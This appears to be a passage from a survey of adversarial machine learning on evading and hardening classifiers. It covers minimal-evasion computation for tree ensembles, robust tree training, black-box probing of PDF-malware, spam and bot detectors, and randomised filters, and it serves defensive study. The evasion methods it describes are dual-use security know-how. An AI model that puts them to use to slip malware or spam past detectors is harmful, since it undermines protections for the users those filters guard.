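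Liu and colleagues' detector instead translates each object in a PDF file into a standard written form, somewhat like the instructions of a computer program. A language model turns this text into numbers that represent its meaning, and a neural network then analyses the objects together with the references between them. These references can show, for example, that one object starts a script stored in another, which a count of scripts would miss. Liu and colleagues report that their most robust version withstood all the attacks in their strongest test of working files, while flagging only 0.07% of benign files in their main dataset. Its overall accuracy was 99.93% on that dataset and 96.62% on a second, extended one.

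If this result holds up, a single classifier with better features has outperformed 1,000 trees using PDFrate's features. However, the result comes from the designers' own evaluation, as did the 2012 claim that PDFrate resisted imitation.

*PDFInspect* (2026) combines metadata, structural counts and a graph of the document in one feature set. On unaltered files, a neural network using these features was 99.3% accurate, and a random forest 97.5%. The researchers argue that an attacker who disguises one kind of evidence will leave the others intact, and they report that the approach is 10–20% more robust than simpler detectors. This argument resembles the original case for PDFrate, which failed because one edit could change many features at once. The significance of the 10–20% gain depends on whether the attacks used to measure it used working files and targeted all three kinds of evidence together.

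## Computing the smallest evasion of a tree ensemble

Šrndić and Laskov had no optimal attack on PDFrate's random forest, which has no gradient to follow. One argument for complexity relies on this kind of difficulty. Even if a small change could let any malicious input evade a complex classifier, the classifier would still be safe if nobody could find that change.

Theory partly supports this argument, because finding the smallest evasion of an ensemble can be very hard in the worst case. But the worst case is weak evidence about the ensembles that people train. In 2016, three researchers at Berkeley computed the smallest evasions of an ensemble of 1,000 trees and found that they were smaller than those of a plain linear classifier.

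### Why combinations are hard in theory

An attacker who can only delete words can easily find the fewest deletions that evade a single linear filter, by deleting the words with the largest weights first. This can be much harder for several linear filters combined by a logical OR. Suppose each filter flags an email only if three particular words are all present. Deleting any one of the three evades that filter, and deleting a word that several filters share evades all of those filters. The attacker therefore wants the smallest set of words that includes at least one of each filter's three. Finding it is a well-known NP-hard problem, so nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case. The difficulty arises only because the filters share words. When they share none, as in the divided SpamAssassin filter, the attacker can deal with each filter separately.

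In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) credit Stevens and Lowd's *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (2013) with a proof that evading an ensemble of linear classifiers is NP-hard. Kantchelian et al. prove a similar result for tree ensembles using 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

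For a puzzle with m clauses, Kantchelian and colleagues build m small trees, one per clause. A tree outputs +1 if the input satisfies its clause and −m if it does not. The total is m if the input satisfies every clause, and at most (m − 1) − m = −1 if it violates any. Anyone who could always find an input with a positive total could therefore solve every such puzzle.

The difficulty in this proof is that the ensemble might not give any input a positive total. A spammer does not face this difficulty because a usable filter lets ordinary email through. The spammer already knows plenty of accepted emails and only needs to find one that is closer to the spam.

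Attackers can also settle for a disguise that is nearly as small as possible, as Lowd and Meek showed for linear filters. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory to classifiers for which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* (Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, 2012) gave an efficient approximation for linear classifiers with more than two labels. None of these results covers tree ensembles, whose accepted region can have almost any shape.

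### Two trees worked out by hand

Kantchelian and colleagues expressed the search for the smallest evasion of a tree ensemble as a mixed integer linear program. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums, and requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. General-purpose software can solve these problems exactly but may take a long time.

An invented example with two trees shows how the translation works. A detector counts the fonts and scripts in a PDF file and adds up the outputs of two trees:

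- Tree 1 gives +2 if the file has fewer than 2 fonts, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives −2 if the file has 5 or more fonts. If it has fewer than 5, the tree gives −1 for fewer than 3 scripts and +2 for 3 or more.

The detector labels a file malicious if the total is above 0. A malicious file with no fonts and 4 scripts scores 2 + 2 = 4. The attacker wants to evade the detector by adding or removing as few fonts and scripts as possible.

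For each split condition, the program has a variable that is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Here, p₁ stands for "fewer than 2 fonts", p₂ for "fewer than 5 fonts" and p₃ for "fewer than 3 scripts". The exact counts are unnecessary, because the trees give the same output for every count between two consecutive thresholds.

Each leaf, an end point where a tree gives its output, also has a variable, which is 1 if the file ends up there. Tree 1 has leaves l₁ (+2) and l₂ (−1). Tree 2 has l₃ (−1, few scripts), l₄ (+2, many scripts) and l₅ (−2, many fonts). The program is then:

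Minimise 2(1 − p₁) + 3(1 − p₂) + 2p₃, subject to

- p₁ ≤ p₂
- l₁ + l₂ = 1 and l₁ = p₁
- l₃ + l₄ + l₅ = 1 and l₃ + l₄ = p₂
- l₃ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l₄
- 2l₁ − l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ − 2l₅ ≤ 0.

The objective is to minimise the number of changes. Leaving the "fewer than 2 fonts" range requires adding two fonts, reaching 5 fonts requires adding three more, and getting below 3 scripts requires removing two.

The constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ keeps the split conditions consistent, since a file with fewer than 2 fonts also has fewer than 5. The next three lines ensure that the file reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, the one its split conditions lead to. For example, l₃ can be 1 only if p₃ is 1. The last constraint requires the trees' total to be 0 or less, so that the detector accepts the file.

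With three split conditions, there are only six consistent possibilities:

| Fonts | Scripts | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 3 or more | +2 | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| 0–1 | 0–2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | 3 or more | −1 | +2 | +1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | 0–2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 or more | 3 or more | −1 | −2 | −3 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 0–2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 7 |

The smallest evasion adds two fonts and removes two scripts, for a total of four changes. Neither half is enough alone.

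The smallest evasion depends on how the attacker measures change. If only the number of altered features matters, the program minimises (1 − p₁) + p₃, and the smallest evasion is to add five fonts and leave the scripts unchanged. The program can also restrict the attacker. If the malware needs all its scripts, the constraint p₃ = 0 raises the minimum from four changes to five. Kantchelian and colleagues mention that such constraints can express dependencies between features.

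An ensemble of 1,000 trees, each up to four tests deep, can have 15,000 split conditions, far too many to list every combination, so the software fixes the variables one by one. It abandons a partial solution as soon as even the most optimistic way of completing it would need more change than an evasion it has already found. When it finishes, it has proved that no smaller evasion exists, so a defender can use the same calculation to certify how much change a classifier withstands.

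### A faster approximate search

Because the exact calculation can be slow, Kantchelian and colleagues also developed an approximate method for altering as few features as possible. At each step, it changes the one feature that moves the sum of the trees' outputs furthest in the attacker's favour, and it stops when the label flips.

Kantchelian and colleagues find the best single-feature change with a method they call symbolic prediction, which goes through each tree only once instead of running the whole ensemble for every useful value of every feature. At each test in a tree, it follows every branch the input could reach with at most one feature changed. At each leaf it reaches, it records which feature would have to change, to what range of values, and how this would affect the tree's output. Adding up these effects across the trees shows which change is best.

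In the records for the file with no fonts and 4 scripts, having at least 2 fonts lowers tree 1's output by 3, and having at least 5 lowers tree 2's by 4. Having fewer than 3 scripts lowers tree 2's output by 3. Adding five fonts therefore lowers the total by 7, from 4 to −3, and the search ends after one step. This solution changes the fewest features possible, but it takes one more change in total than the exact solution above. In larger ensembles, the search can also change more features than necessary, because the best pair of changes may not include the best single change.

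### Distinguishing handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell a 2 from a 6. Each image has 784 pixels, and each pixel is a feature with a value between 0 and 1. They chose this task partly because pixels can vary independently, unlike the features of a PDF file. They trained seven kinds of classifier on 11,876 images and selected 100 test images that all seven classified correctly.

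| Classifier | Test error | Smallest evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, penalty on absolute weights | 1.5% | Exact |
| Linear, penalty on squared weights | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees) | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | Exact |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers (30 per digit) | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Approximate |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.25% | Approximate |

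Boosted trees are an ensemble built one tree at a time, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. The ensemble of linear classifiers labels an image as the digit whose best-matching member gives the higher score.

They measured the size of an evasion in four ways: the number of pixels changed, the total change over all pixels, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the largest change to any one pixel. By all four measures, the boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest classifiers to evade. The nonlinear SVM seemed the hardest. The neural network and the ensemble of linear classifiers were about equally robust, even though they work differently.

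The linear classifiers made at least six times as many errors as the tree ensembles on unaltered images but were harder to evade. This comparison is fair because the solver found the smallest possible evasions for both. The nonlinear SVM and the neural network may be easier to evade than they appear, since a more thorough search might have found smaller evasions.

Jumps in the trees' output may explain part of the result. A barely visible change to one pixel hardly affects a linear classifier's score, but it can switch a tree to a completely different output if the pixel's value is just below a threshold. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the trees also did worst when the size of an evasion was measured only by the number of pixels changed.

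Of the two linear classifiers, the one trained with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights was much easier to evade. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to its large weights on a few pixels. Spam filters that depend on a few words have the same weakness.

The ensemble of linear classifiers is a type of model that Stevens and Lowd had proved hard to evade in the worst case, but the solver still found its exact smallest evasion.

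### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues then used their approximate attack to make the boosted trees more robust, a method they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they altered a copy of every training image, changing up to 28 pixels in the way that most misled the ensemble built so far. They trained the next tree on the original and altered images together, all with their correct labels. Each round's altered images replaced those from the round before. Over 1,000 rounds, they used more than 11 million altered images.

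The hardened ensemble needed deeper trees, with up to six tests in a row instead of four. Its test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original, a difference of about one image out of 1,990. Evading it seemed to require changing more pixels than evading any other classifier in the study, including the nonlinear SVM. But by the other three measures, it was significantly easier to evade than the original boosted trees. The training had used only attacks that changed a few pixels by any amount, and the ensemble became more sensitive to small changes spread over many pixels.

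For the hardened ensemble, the exact search was still running after a day on a six-core machine, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best evasions found within an hour. These evasions prove that the ensemble became easier to evade by the other three measures, but not that it became harder to evade by number of pixels, because the search may have missed smaller evasions. The search also started from solutions found by the same approximate attack that the ensemble had been trained to resist.

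### Trees trained for the worst case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest why adversarial boosting failed under the other measures. Boosting never revises a tree after adding it, so the earliest trees, which were trained on few altered images, remain in the ensemble and may be its weak point. Chen and colleagues therefore changed how the algorithm builds every tree, including the first.

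An ordinary learning algorithm chooses each test in a tree by trying many features and thresholds and keeping the one that best separates the classes. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can move every feature of every training example up or down by as much as ε. An example within ε of the threshold could then end up on either side. Their algorithm scores each possible test by the worst result the attacker could cause, and chooses the feature j and threshold η with the best such score:

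(j*, η*) = arg max over j, η of [ min S(j, η, I′) ],

where S is the usual score for how well a test separates the classes, and the minimum is over all versions I′ of the training examples that the attacker could produce.

In an illustration with ten examples, the ordinary algorithm chooses a test that classifies 80% of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker could make every answer wrong. The robust algorithm chooses a test that classifies only 70% correctly, but those answers stay correct whatever the attacker does.

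Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four possibilities: the attacker moves none of the examples near the threshold, moves them all to its left, moves them all to its right, or swaps those on the left with those on the right.

They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and measured robustness as the average change needed to evade the classifier, taking the size of a change to be the largest change to any one feature. Besides Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method, they used an approximate attack by Cheng and colleagues that needs no gradient and uses only the classifier's labels. The attack measures how far an input must move in a given direction before its label changes, then adjusts the direction to shorten this distance.

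| Task | Trees | Accuracy, ordinary / robust | Exact minimum, ordinary / robust | Approximate attack, ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 96.4% / 97.8% | 0.201 / 0.406 | 0.215 / 0.411 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 77.3% / 78.6% | 0.047 / 0.114 | 0.060 / 0.139 |
| RNA sequences | 80 | 96.5% / 88.0% | 0.034 / 0.054 | 0.053 / 0.062 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 99.8% / 99.7% | 0.064 / 0.315 | 0.168 / 0.406 |
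| Spam web pages | 100 | 99.2% / 98.3% | Timed out | 0.024 / 0.049 |
| Particle collisions | 300 | 76.0% / 70.9% | Timed out | 0.014 / 0.022 |

On the digit task, robust training made the smallest evasion almost five times as large and barely reduced accuracy. The gain was smaller on the other tasks, and the robust ensemble for RNA sequences made more than three times as many errors as the ordinary one. Training for a given ε does not guarantee protection up to ε. Chen and colleagues trained the RNA ensemble for changes of up to 0.2, but a change of 0.054 was enough on average to evade it.

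They also trained single trees on two of these tasks, breast cancer and diabetes. With robust training, the single tree's average smallest evasion was 0.463 on breast cancer and 0.203 on diabetes, both larger than the ensemble's, though the ensembles were more accurate. With ordinary training, the ensemble was harder to evade than the single tree on breast cancer but easier on diabetes. These results don't suggest that adding trees reliably makes the smallest evasion larger, but the evidence is weak because the single trees used a different scoring rule and the test sets were small.

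Adding trees to an ensemble makes its smallest evasion harder to compute. Each leaf of a single tree covers a fixed range of values for every feature, so measuring the distance from the input to each leaf with the wrong label is enough to find the tree's smallest evasion. In an ensemble, the output depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree, and the number of combinations can double or more with each added tree.

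Later methods describe the attacker more realistically. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), a method called TREANT lets the designer write rules for what an attacker can change, but is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every split. Vos and Verwer's GROOT, introduced in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), computes the worst case much faster and lets the designer set separate limits for each feature. A malware detector could then allow for attackers who can easily add fonts but cannot remove scripts. The designer can also set the share of inputs that attackers are likely to alter, to avoid lowering accuracy for everyone to stop rare attacks.

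### Why a hard calculation gives little protection

The ensembles in Kantchelian and colleagues' proof encode difficult logic puzzles, but finding the smallest evasion can be much easier when the trees are trained on data. The solver handled an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees.

The exact method failed on some trained ensembles, including two in Chen and colleagues' study, but that did not make them safe. The approximate attack succeeded on every example tested. It evaded the ordinary web spam detector by changing features by an average of at most 2.4% of their range, even though the exact method could not find the true minimum in the time available.

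An approximate evasion is larger than necessary, but often not by much. On the digit task, the approximate attack changed the images 2.6 times as much as it needed to for the ordinary ensemble. In the other tasks with an exact answer, the excess was between 7% and 56%. An attacker can accept this if the disguised input still has its intended effect. For example, a spammer who can change ten words without ruining the message doesn't need to know whether four or six would have been enough.

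The difficulty of computing the smallest evasion may harm the defender more than the attacker, because the defender needs the exact minimum to know how secure the classifier is. A defender who used only the approximate attack would have judged the ordinary digit ensemble to be 2.6 times as robust as it was.

Training a robust classifier can be harder than attacking one. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi studied neural networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They proved that attacking such a network is NP-hard, but that ensuring during training that it is robust, even for one example, belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe to be harder. This is because the defender has to find weights for which no change to the example fools the network, while an attacker needs only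 one change that does. They suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers so often defeat supposedly robust classifiers.

They also describe a way to reverse the advantage by checking each input for robustness when it arrives instead of trying to guarantee robustness in training. Attacking is then harder than defending in the worst case, but the defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input.

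## Probing feature-bagged and randomised ensembles

Kantchelian and colleagues' solver needs a complete copy of the trees, but most deployed filters reveal only whether they accept or reject an input. Sethi and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees only these decisions, and found that an ensemble of 50 classifiers was about as easy to evade as a single one. This result is less damaging to ensembles than it first appears, because the simulated attacker was satisfied with any input that the classifier accepted.

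### Random probes on five features

Sethi and colleagues expected this result because, in their model problem, random inputs pass a majority vote over 101 features as often as they pass a rule that checks only one. Five features, each again 1 for the legitimate example and 0 for the malicious one, give only 32 possible inputs, so it is easy to count how many each kind of classifier accepts.

| Classifier | Accepts an input if | Inputs accepted | Changes needed from the malicious example |
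|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature rule | One chosen feature is 1 | 16 of 32 | 1 |
| Majority vote | At least three features are 1 | 16 of 32 | 3 |
| One-class, legitimate data | All five features are 1 | 1 of 32 | 5 |
| One-class, malicious data | At least one feature is 1 | 31 of 32 | 1 |

The majority vote accepts the ten inputs with three 1s, the five with four and the one with five, which makes 16, the same number as the one-feature rule. (This holds only for an odd number of features. With four features, a vote that requires three of them accepts 5 inputs out of 16.)

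Sethi and colleagues also ask how much a successful attacker learns about the legitimate training data. An attacker who gets past the one-class rule for legitimate data has found the training example. Under the one-feature rule or the majority vote, it could be any of the 16 accepted inputs. The two rules are equally revealing by this count, but the inputs that the majority vote accepts have 3.4 legitimate values on average, compared with 3 for the one-feature rule, so the ensemble reveals slightly more.

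### Exploring and exploiting

Real data sets have too many possible inputs for an attacker to try at random. *'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2017) divided the attack into two phases. The attacker knows the number, type and range of the features, but not the learning algorithm or the training data, and can submit 1,000 probes.

In the exploration phase, the attacker starts from one accepted input, submits random variations of it and keeps those that the classifier accepts. These become starting points for further variations, which get larger when the classifier accepts a high proportion of them. In the exploitation phase, the attacker blends pairs of accepted inputs and adds small random changes to produce 2,000 attack inputs without further feedback. This works if inputs that lie between two accepted ones are usually accepted too. With a linear classifier they always are,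 unless the random changes cause a rejection.

In another version of the attack, the attacker concentrates the probes near the classifier's boundary, trains a linear substitute model on the answers, and checks new attack inputs against the substitute. This produces more varied attack inputs.

Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu tried both versions on ten data sets, including three from security: spam, network intrusion, and mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. Against a single linear SVM, an average of 97.7% of the blending attack's inputs and 91.2% of the substitute attack's inputs got through. The substitute did not have to be accurate. On one data set it labelled only 42% of the original examples correctly, yet 99% of the attack inputs got through.

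The blending attack succeeded 83% of the time on average against a single decision tree and 90% of the time against a random forest of 50 trees. The substitute attack averaged 62% against the tree and 73% against the forest. The forest looks worse mainly because of the spam data, where the blending attack succeeded 8% of the time against the tree and 99% of the time against the forest. Without the spam data, the blending attack's averages are 91% for the tree and 88% for the forest.

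Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) give a longer account of the same attacks in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*. They explain that the spam tree relied on a few key features, which the random changes tended to miss. An attacker who knew those features could probably have evaded the tree easily. The pattern was the same in Biggio and colleagues' spam filters, where evenly spread weights were a disadvantage against an attacker who changed words at random.

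Sethi and Kantardzic also tested Google's online prediction service, which did not disclose its model type. On the three security data sets, between 97% and 100% of the attack inputs got through. They then simulated a defender who blocks anything that closely resembles an earlier attack input. This stopped 45% of new inputs from the blending attack on average, but on eight of the ten data sets it stopped none from the substitute attack.

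### Fifty classifiers against one

To test complex learning directly, Sethi and colleagues trained an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs, each on a random half of the features, and combined them by majority vote. They compared it with a single linear SVM on five data sets, using the blending attack. The last two columns of the table concern disagreement among the ensemble's members, which the researchers measured separately.

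| Data set | Ensemble's accuracy | Attack inputs accepted | Of these, uncertain | Uncertain after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 10 features | 100% | 98.0% | 28% | 1% |
| Mouse movements | 100% | 99.6% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Phishing websites | 93.1% | 97.8% | 62% | 19% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 92.8% | 73% | 22% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 66% | 16% |

The attack's success rate against the single SVM differed from these figures by only one percentage point on average. This agrees with the five-feature example. However, the test could hardly have shown a large advantage for either design, because almost every attack input got through. Comparing how many probes the attacker needed to reach a given success rate might have been more informative.

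Sethi and colleagues trained an ensemble of the same design on the original data. They counted an accepted input as uncertain if the shares of members voting "legitimate" and "malicious" differed by no more than 0.5. This is essentially Smutz and Stavrou's rule for PDFrate, so the table also shows how well that rule would detect these attacks. On average, it would mark about half of the accepted inputs as uncertain.

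An attacker can avoid this by training another ensemble on the probes and the defender's answers. In Sethi and colleagues' experiments, the attacker discarded every accepted probe on which fewer than about 90% of this ensemble's members agreed, and built new inputs only from the rest. The share of uncertain inputs fell from about 50% to 12% on average, and the attack's success rate rose to 99.9%. On the mouse movement data, the defender would have detected almost nothing by looking for disagreement.

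Smutz and Stavrou had not tested their rule against an attacker who tried to make the ensemble's members agree. This experiment did, and the attacker needed neither the ensemble's scores nor a copy of its training data. The experiment does not directly test PDFrate, however, because the simulated attacker could choose any combination of feature values, whereas an altered PDF must still work as malware.

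### Strict classifiers and hidden features

One-class classifiers blocked more attacks than two-class classifiers. With ten synthetic features, the blending attack succeeded 4% of the time against a one-class SVM, compared with 99% against a linear two-class SVM. With two synthetic features, the rates were 56% and 89%, and on the mouse movement data they were 88% and 99%. Sethi and colleagues left out the other data sets partly because the one-class models were not accurate enough on them.

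Sethi and colleagues object that such strict classifiers leave the defender in a worse position after a successful attack. A defender normally responds to new attacks by retraining the classifier to recognise them. If the attack inputs have nearly the same feature values as legitimate ones, retraining cannot separate them, and the defender has to find new features and collect new data. By their measure, 67% of the attack inputs aimed at the one-class model resembled legitimate data in both synthetic tests, and 23% did in the mouse movement test. For the two-class model, the figures were 0% and 10% in the synthetic tests and 1% in the mouse movement test.

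However, Sethi and colleagues measured this resemblance using another one-class SVM with the same settings as the defender's. An input that passes one such model is likely to pass the other, so the resemblance is partly a result of how they measured it. The 4% success rate also seems no worse an outcome than 99% unless recovering from an attack is very expensive.

Sethi and colleagues propose holding some informative features back from the deployed classifier, because probing cannot reveal the importance of features that do not affect its answers. In their test, they trained the ensemble on a random half of the features and hid the rest. The attack still succeeded about 99% of the time, but the share of uncertain inputs under the filtered attack rose from 12% to 39% on average. A second classifier, trained only on the hidden features, accepted between 32% and 67% of the attack inputs, so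 a defender could use it to detect many of them.

The ensemble's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.4% on the phishing data and from 99.5% to 94.9% on the digits 1 and 7. On the digits, that is about ten times as many errors. Hiding features can also make targeted evasion easier. If the defender in the five-feature example hides two features and takes a majority vote over the other three, the attacker has to change two features instead of three.

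Sethi and colleagues argue that this does not violate Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker knows that the features exist and is wrong only about their importance. But an attacker who learns how the defence works has good reason to imitate every available feature, whether or not the classifier appears to use it. The reserve classifier would then lose much of its value.

### Why the targeted case remains open

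The main objection to using these experiments as evidence against ensembles is that all the attacks are indiscriminate. The simulated attacker never starts with a particular spam email or phishing page, and the experiments include no test of whether an accepted input could still do harm. The attack inputs are rows of numbers produced by random changes and blending, and some may not correspond to any possible email or network connection.

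How much this matters depends on the application. A bot that has to pass as a person can use almost any mouse movement that the detector accepts, because the movement serves no other purpose. But a phishing page also has to imitate a particular bank and collect passwords, and a blend of two harmless pages does neither, even if the classifier accepts it.

Most earlier studies had assumed that an attacker gives up when a disguise requires too many changes. Sethi and colleagues chose indiscriminate attacks to study attackers who do not give up. Their objection to the earlier assumption is fair, since attackers can sometimes start again with a completely different input. But their experiments cannot show that spreading weight over more features fails to protect against targeted attacks, because they do not measure how far a given malicious input has to move. In the five-feature example, the ensemble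 triples that distance.

### Choosing a filter at random

Another way to hinder a probing attacker is to make the classifier unpredictable. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio and colleagues proposed choosing at random from a set of filters. They analysed this approach using Dalvi and colleagues' game between classifier and adversary.

In their example, getting an email through is worth 5 to the spammer. Changing the email enough to evade the lenient filter costs 3, and evading the strict filter costs 6. A spammer who knows that the lenient filter is in use changes the email and gains 2. Evading the strict filter isn't worthwhile because it costs more than getting the email through is worth.

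Suppose the defender chooses between the two filters with a coin toss, and the spammer does not see the result. The cheaper change works half the time, so its expected value is 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5. The more expensive change always works, but its value is 5 − 6 = −1. The spammer does best by sending the email unchanged, which both filters catch.

The strict filter alone would also have deterred this spammer. The coin toss has the advantage that legitimate emails flagged only by the strict filter now get through half the time. But whether it deters the spammer depends on the costs. If the cheaper change cost 2 instead of 3, its expected value would be 0.5, so the spammer would make it and succeed half the time.

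Biggio and colleagues tested the idea on SpamAssassin. They trained 100 sets of weights for its 619 tests, each on a different random sample of 1,000 emails, and assumed that the defender would choose one set at random, with each equally likely. The filters missed 0.97% of spam without an attack, 19.55% when the spammer knew the chosen weights, and 11.21% when the spammer knew all 100 sets but not which one the defender had chosen. On average, the filters flagged 0.69% of legitimate email in every case.

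Uncertainty about the weights prevented a little over 40% of the misses, even though the spammer knew a great deal. Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack by lowering the scores of individual tests, without editing any emails, and assumed that the effort each change required equalled the reduction in the score. They let the spammer lower any score, which favoured the attack.

The experiment also favoured the defender by letting the spammer respond only once, without feedback. The filter chose from only 100 sets of weights, so a spammer who could send test emails might soon have narrowed them down. Biggio and colleagues also did not compare the random choice with a filter that averages all 100 sets. Such a filter might have been harder to evade than a filter using just one set, as their later experiments with bagging suggest, and it would not have depended on secrecy.

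The defender can also randomise the threshold of a single classifier. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý et al., 2014) analysed this for a network intrusion detector. Random thresholds forced a rational attacker to design less efficient attacks, which substantially lowered the defender's expected loss.

### What randomness hides

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, asked how much choosing among classifiers at random prevents an attacker from learning about them. They first showed that if a defender can efficiently learn a fixed classifier from labelled examples, however complex it is, an attacker can efficiently learn to imitate it from its outputs. The attacker can use the same learning algorithm, and has the advantage that some classifier of that type fits the outputs perfectly.

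The result weakens the idea that complexity alone prevents reverse engineering. But it guarantees only that the imitation will be accurate on ordinary inputs, so the imitation could still be wrong about the unusual inputs an attacker creates.

Randomising adds an error that the attacker cannot remove by collecting more data. Suppose the defender has two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and uses the first with probability p. An attacker who models the mixture as one fixed classifier will do best by imitating whichever member the defender uses more often. The imitation then differs from the defender's answer on a share

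Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

of inputs. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs, an even mixture gives the attacker an error of 5%. If the defender uses one of them 80% of the time, the error is only 2%.

Two accurate classifiers cannot disagree often, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they do. If each makes mistakes on 1% of inputs, they disagree on at most 2%, and the attacker's error cannot exceed 1%. In an experiment with Enron corpus emails, Vorobeychik and Li divided the features between two classifiers and chose between them at random. This made imitation less accurate, but the advantage faded when they trained the classifiers on more emails, probably because the classifiers then agreed more often.

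The defender therefore has to weigh the attacker's error against the defender's own. If the first classifier has an error rate of ε₁ and the second has a lower or equal rate of ε₂, Vorobeychik and Li's defender chooses p to maximise

β · Δ · min(p, 1 − p) − (1 − β) · [p · ε₁ + (1 − p) · ε₂],

where β is the importance of misleading the attacker, from 0 to 1. Between p = 0 and p = ½, raising p by a small amount changes this value at a constant rate, βΔ − (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂). If the rate is positive, p should rise all the way to ½. If it is negative, p should be 0. Beyond ½, both parts of the expression get worse or stay the same.

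The best policy is therefore nearly always to toss a fair coin or to use only the better classifier. Suppose the error rates are 3% and 1% and the classifiers disagree on 4% of inputs. With β = 0.5, the rate is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so the defender should toss a coin. With β = 0.3, it is 0.3 × 0.04 − 0.7 × 0.02 = −0.002, so the defender should use only the better classifier. This surprised Vorobeychik and Li, who had expected the probability to shift gradually towards the better classifier as its advantage grew.

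They found much the same pattern when they modelled the attacks themselves. With two classifiers, an even random choice between them was best against targeted attacks, while using only the more accurate one was typically best against indiscriminate attacks. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, a 2015 paper, objects that methods for learning under attack usually ignore operational constraints and allow only fixed decisions.

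### Asking the same question five times

Sethi and colleagues tested a randomised version of their ensemble of 50 SVMs. It accepts an input with a probability equal to the share of members that vote "legitimate", instead of following the majority. If 40 of the 50 members vote "legitimate", the ensemble accepts the input 80% of the time.

This lowered the success rate of the blending attack by 22.9% on average. The ensemble had accepted some probes by chance, and the inputs that the attacker built from them often failed. Sethi and colleagues then let the attacker submit every probe five times and keep only those that the ensemble accepted every time. The success rate rose by 16.7%, to within about 5% of the rate against the ensemble without randomisation.

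Repetition works because the random answers are independent. If a share q of the members votes "legitimate", the probability of five acceptances in a row is q⁵:

| Members voting "legitimate" | Accepted once | Accepted five times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The probes left to the attacker are mostly those on which nearly all the members agree, which are also the ones that best avoid Smutz and Stavrou's "uncertain" label. An attacker who queries an ordinary majority vote learns only whether more than half of the members accept an input. If the vote is randomised, the attacker can estimate the share that accept it by repeating the query, and so gradually learn the score that Smutz and Stavrou wanted to hide.

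This requires the attacker to make up to five times as many queries. A defender could limit queries, or always give the same answer to the same input. The second measure would make it useless to repeat an identical probe, but the attacker could try submitting slightly different versions of each probe instead.

### Random mixtures against a white-box attacker

Later theory, mostly about neural networks, assumes that the attacker already knows every classifier in the ensemble and how often the defender uses each one, instead of having to learn the classifiers by probing. The attacker still does not know which one the defender will choose for the next input.

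An invented example with two filters, A and B, shows what randomness can still achieve. A spammer has 100 emails and can make a limited number of changes to each one:

| What the spammer can achieve within the limit | Emails |
|---|---|
| Evade both filters with the same changes | 10 |
| Evade only A | 10 |
| Evade only B | 20 |
| Evade either one, but not both with the same changes | 40 |
| Evade neither | 20 |

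If the defender always uses A, 10 + 10 + 40 = 60 emails get through. If the defender always uses B, 70 do. With a coin toss for each email, the first 10 always get through and the next 70 get through half the time, so 45 get through on average. The coin toss is better than either filter because the spammer has to guess for the 40 emails.

In general, let a be the share of emails that can evade only A, b the share that can evade only B, and e the share that can evade either but not both at once. The coin toss beats the better filter if

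e > |a − b|.

Here, 0.4 is greater than 0.1, so it does. If the same changes usually fool both filters, e is small and the coin toss can be worse than using the better filter alone. As in Vorobeychik and Li's analysis, either the coin toss or the better filter alone is always at least as good as choosing with uneven probabilities. The benefit is also limited because the spammer can always attack the filter that the defender uses at least half the time, so a mixture of two filters lets through at least half as many emails as the better filter does alone.

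In *Randomization matters*, Rafael Pinot and colleagues (2020) gave a general argument for such mixtures. They proved that, under mild conditions on the data, for any fixed classifier there is a randomised one that outperforms it. They also built randomised neural networks that appeared much more robust than networks given standard adversarial training.

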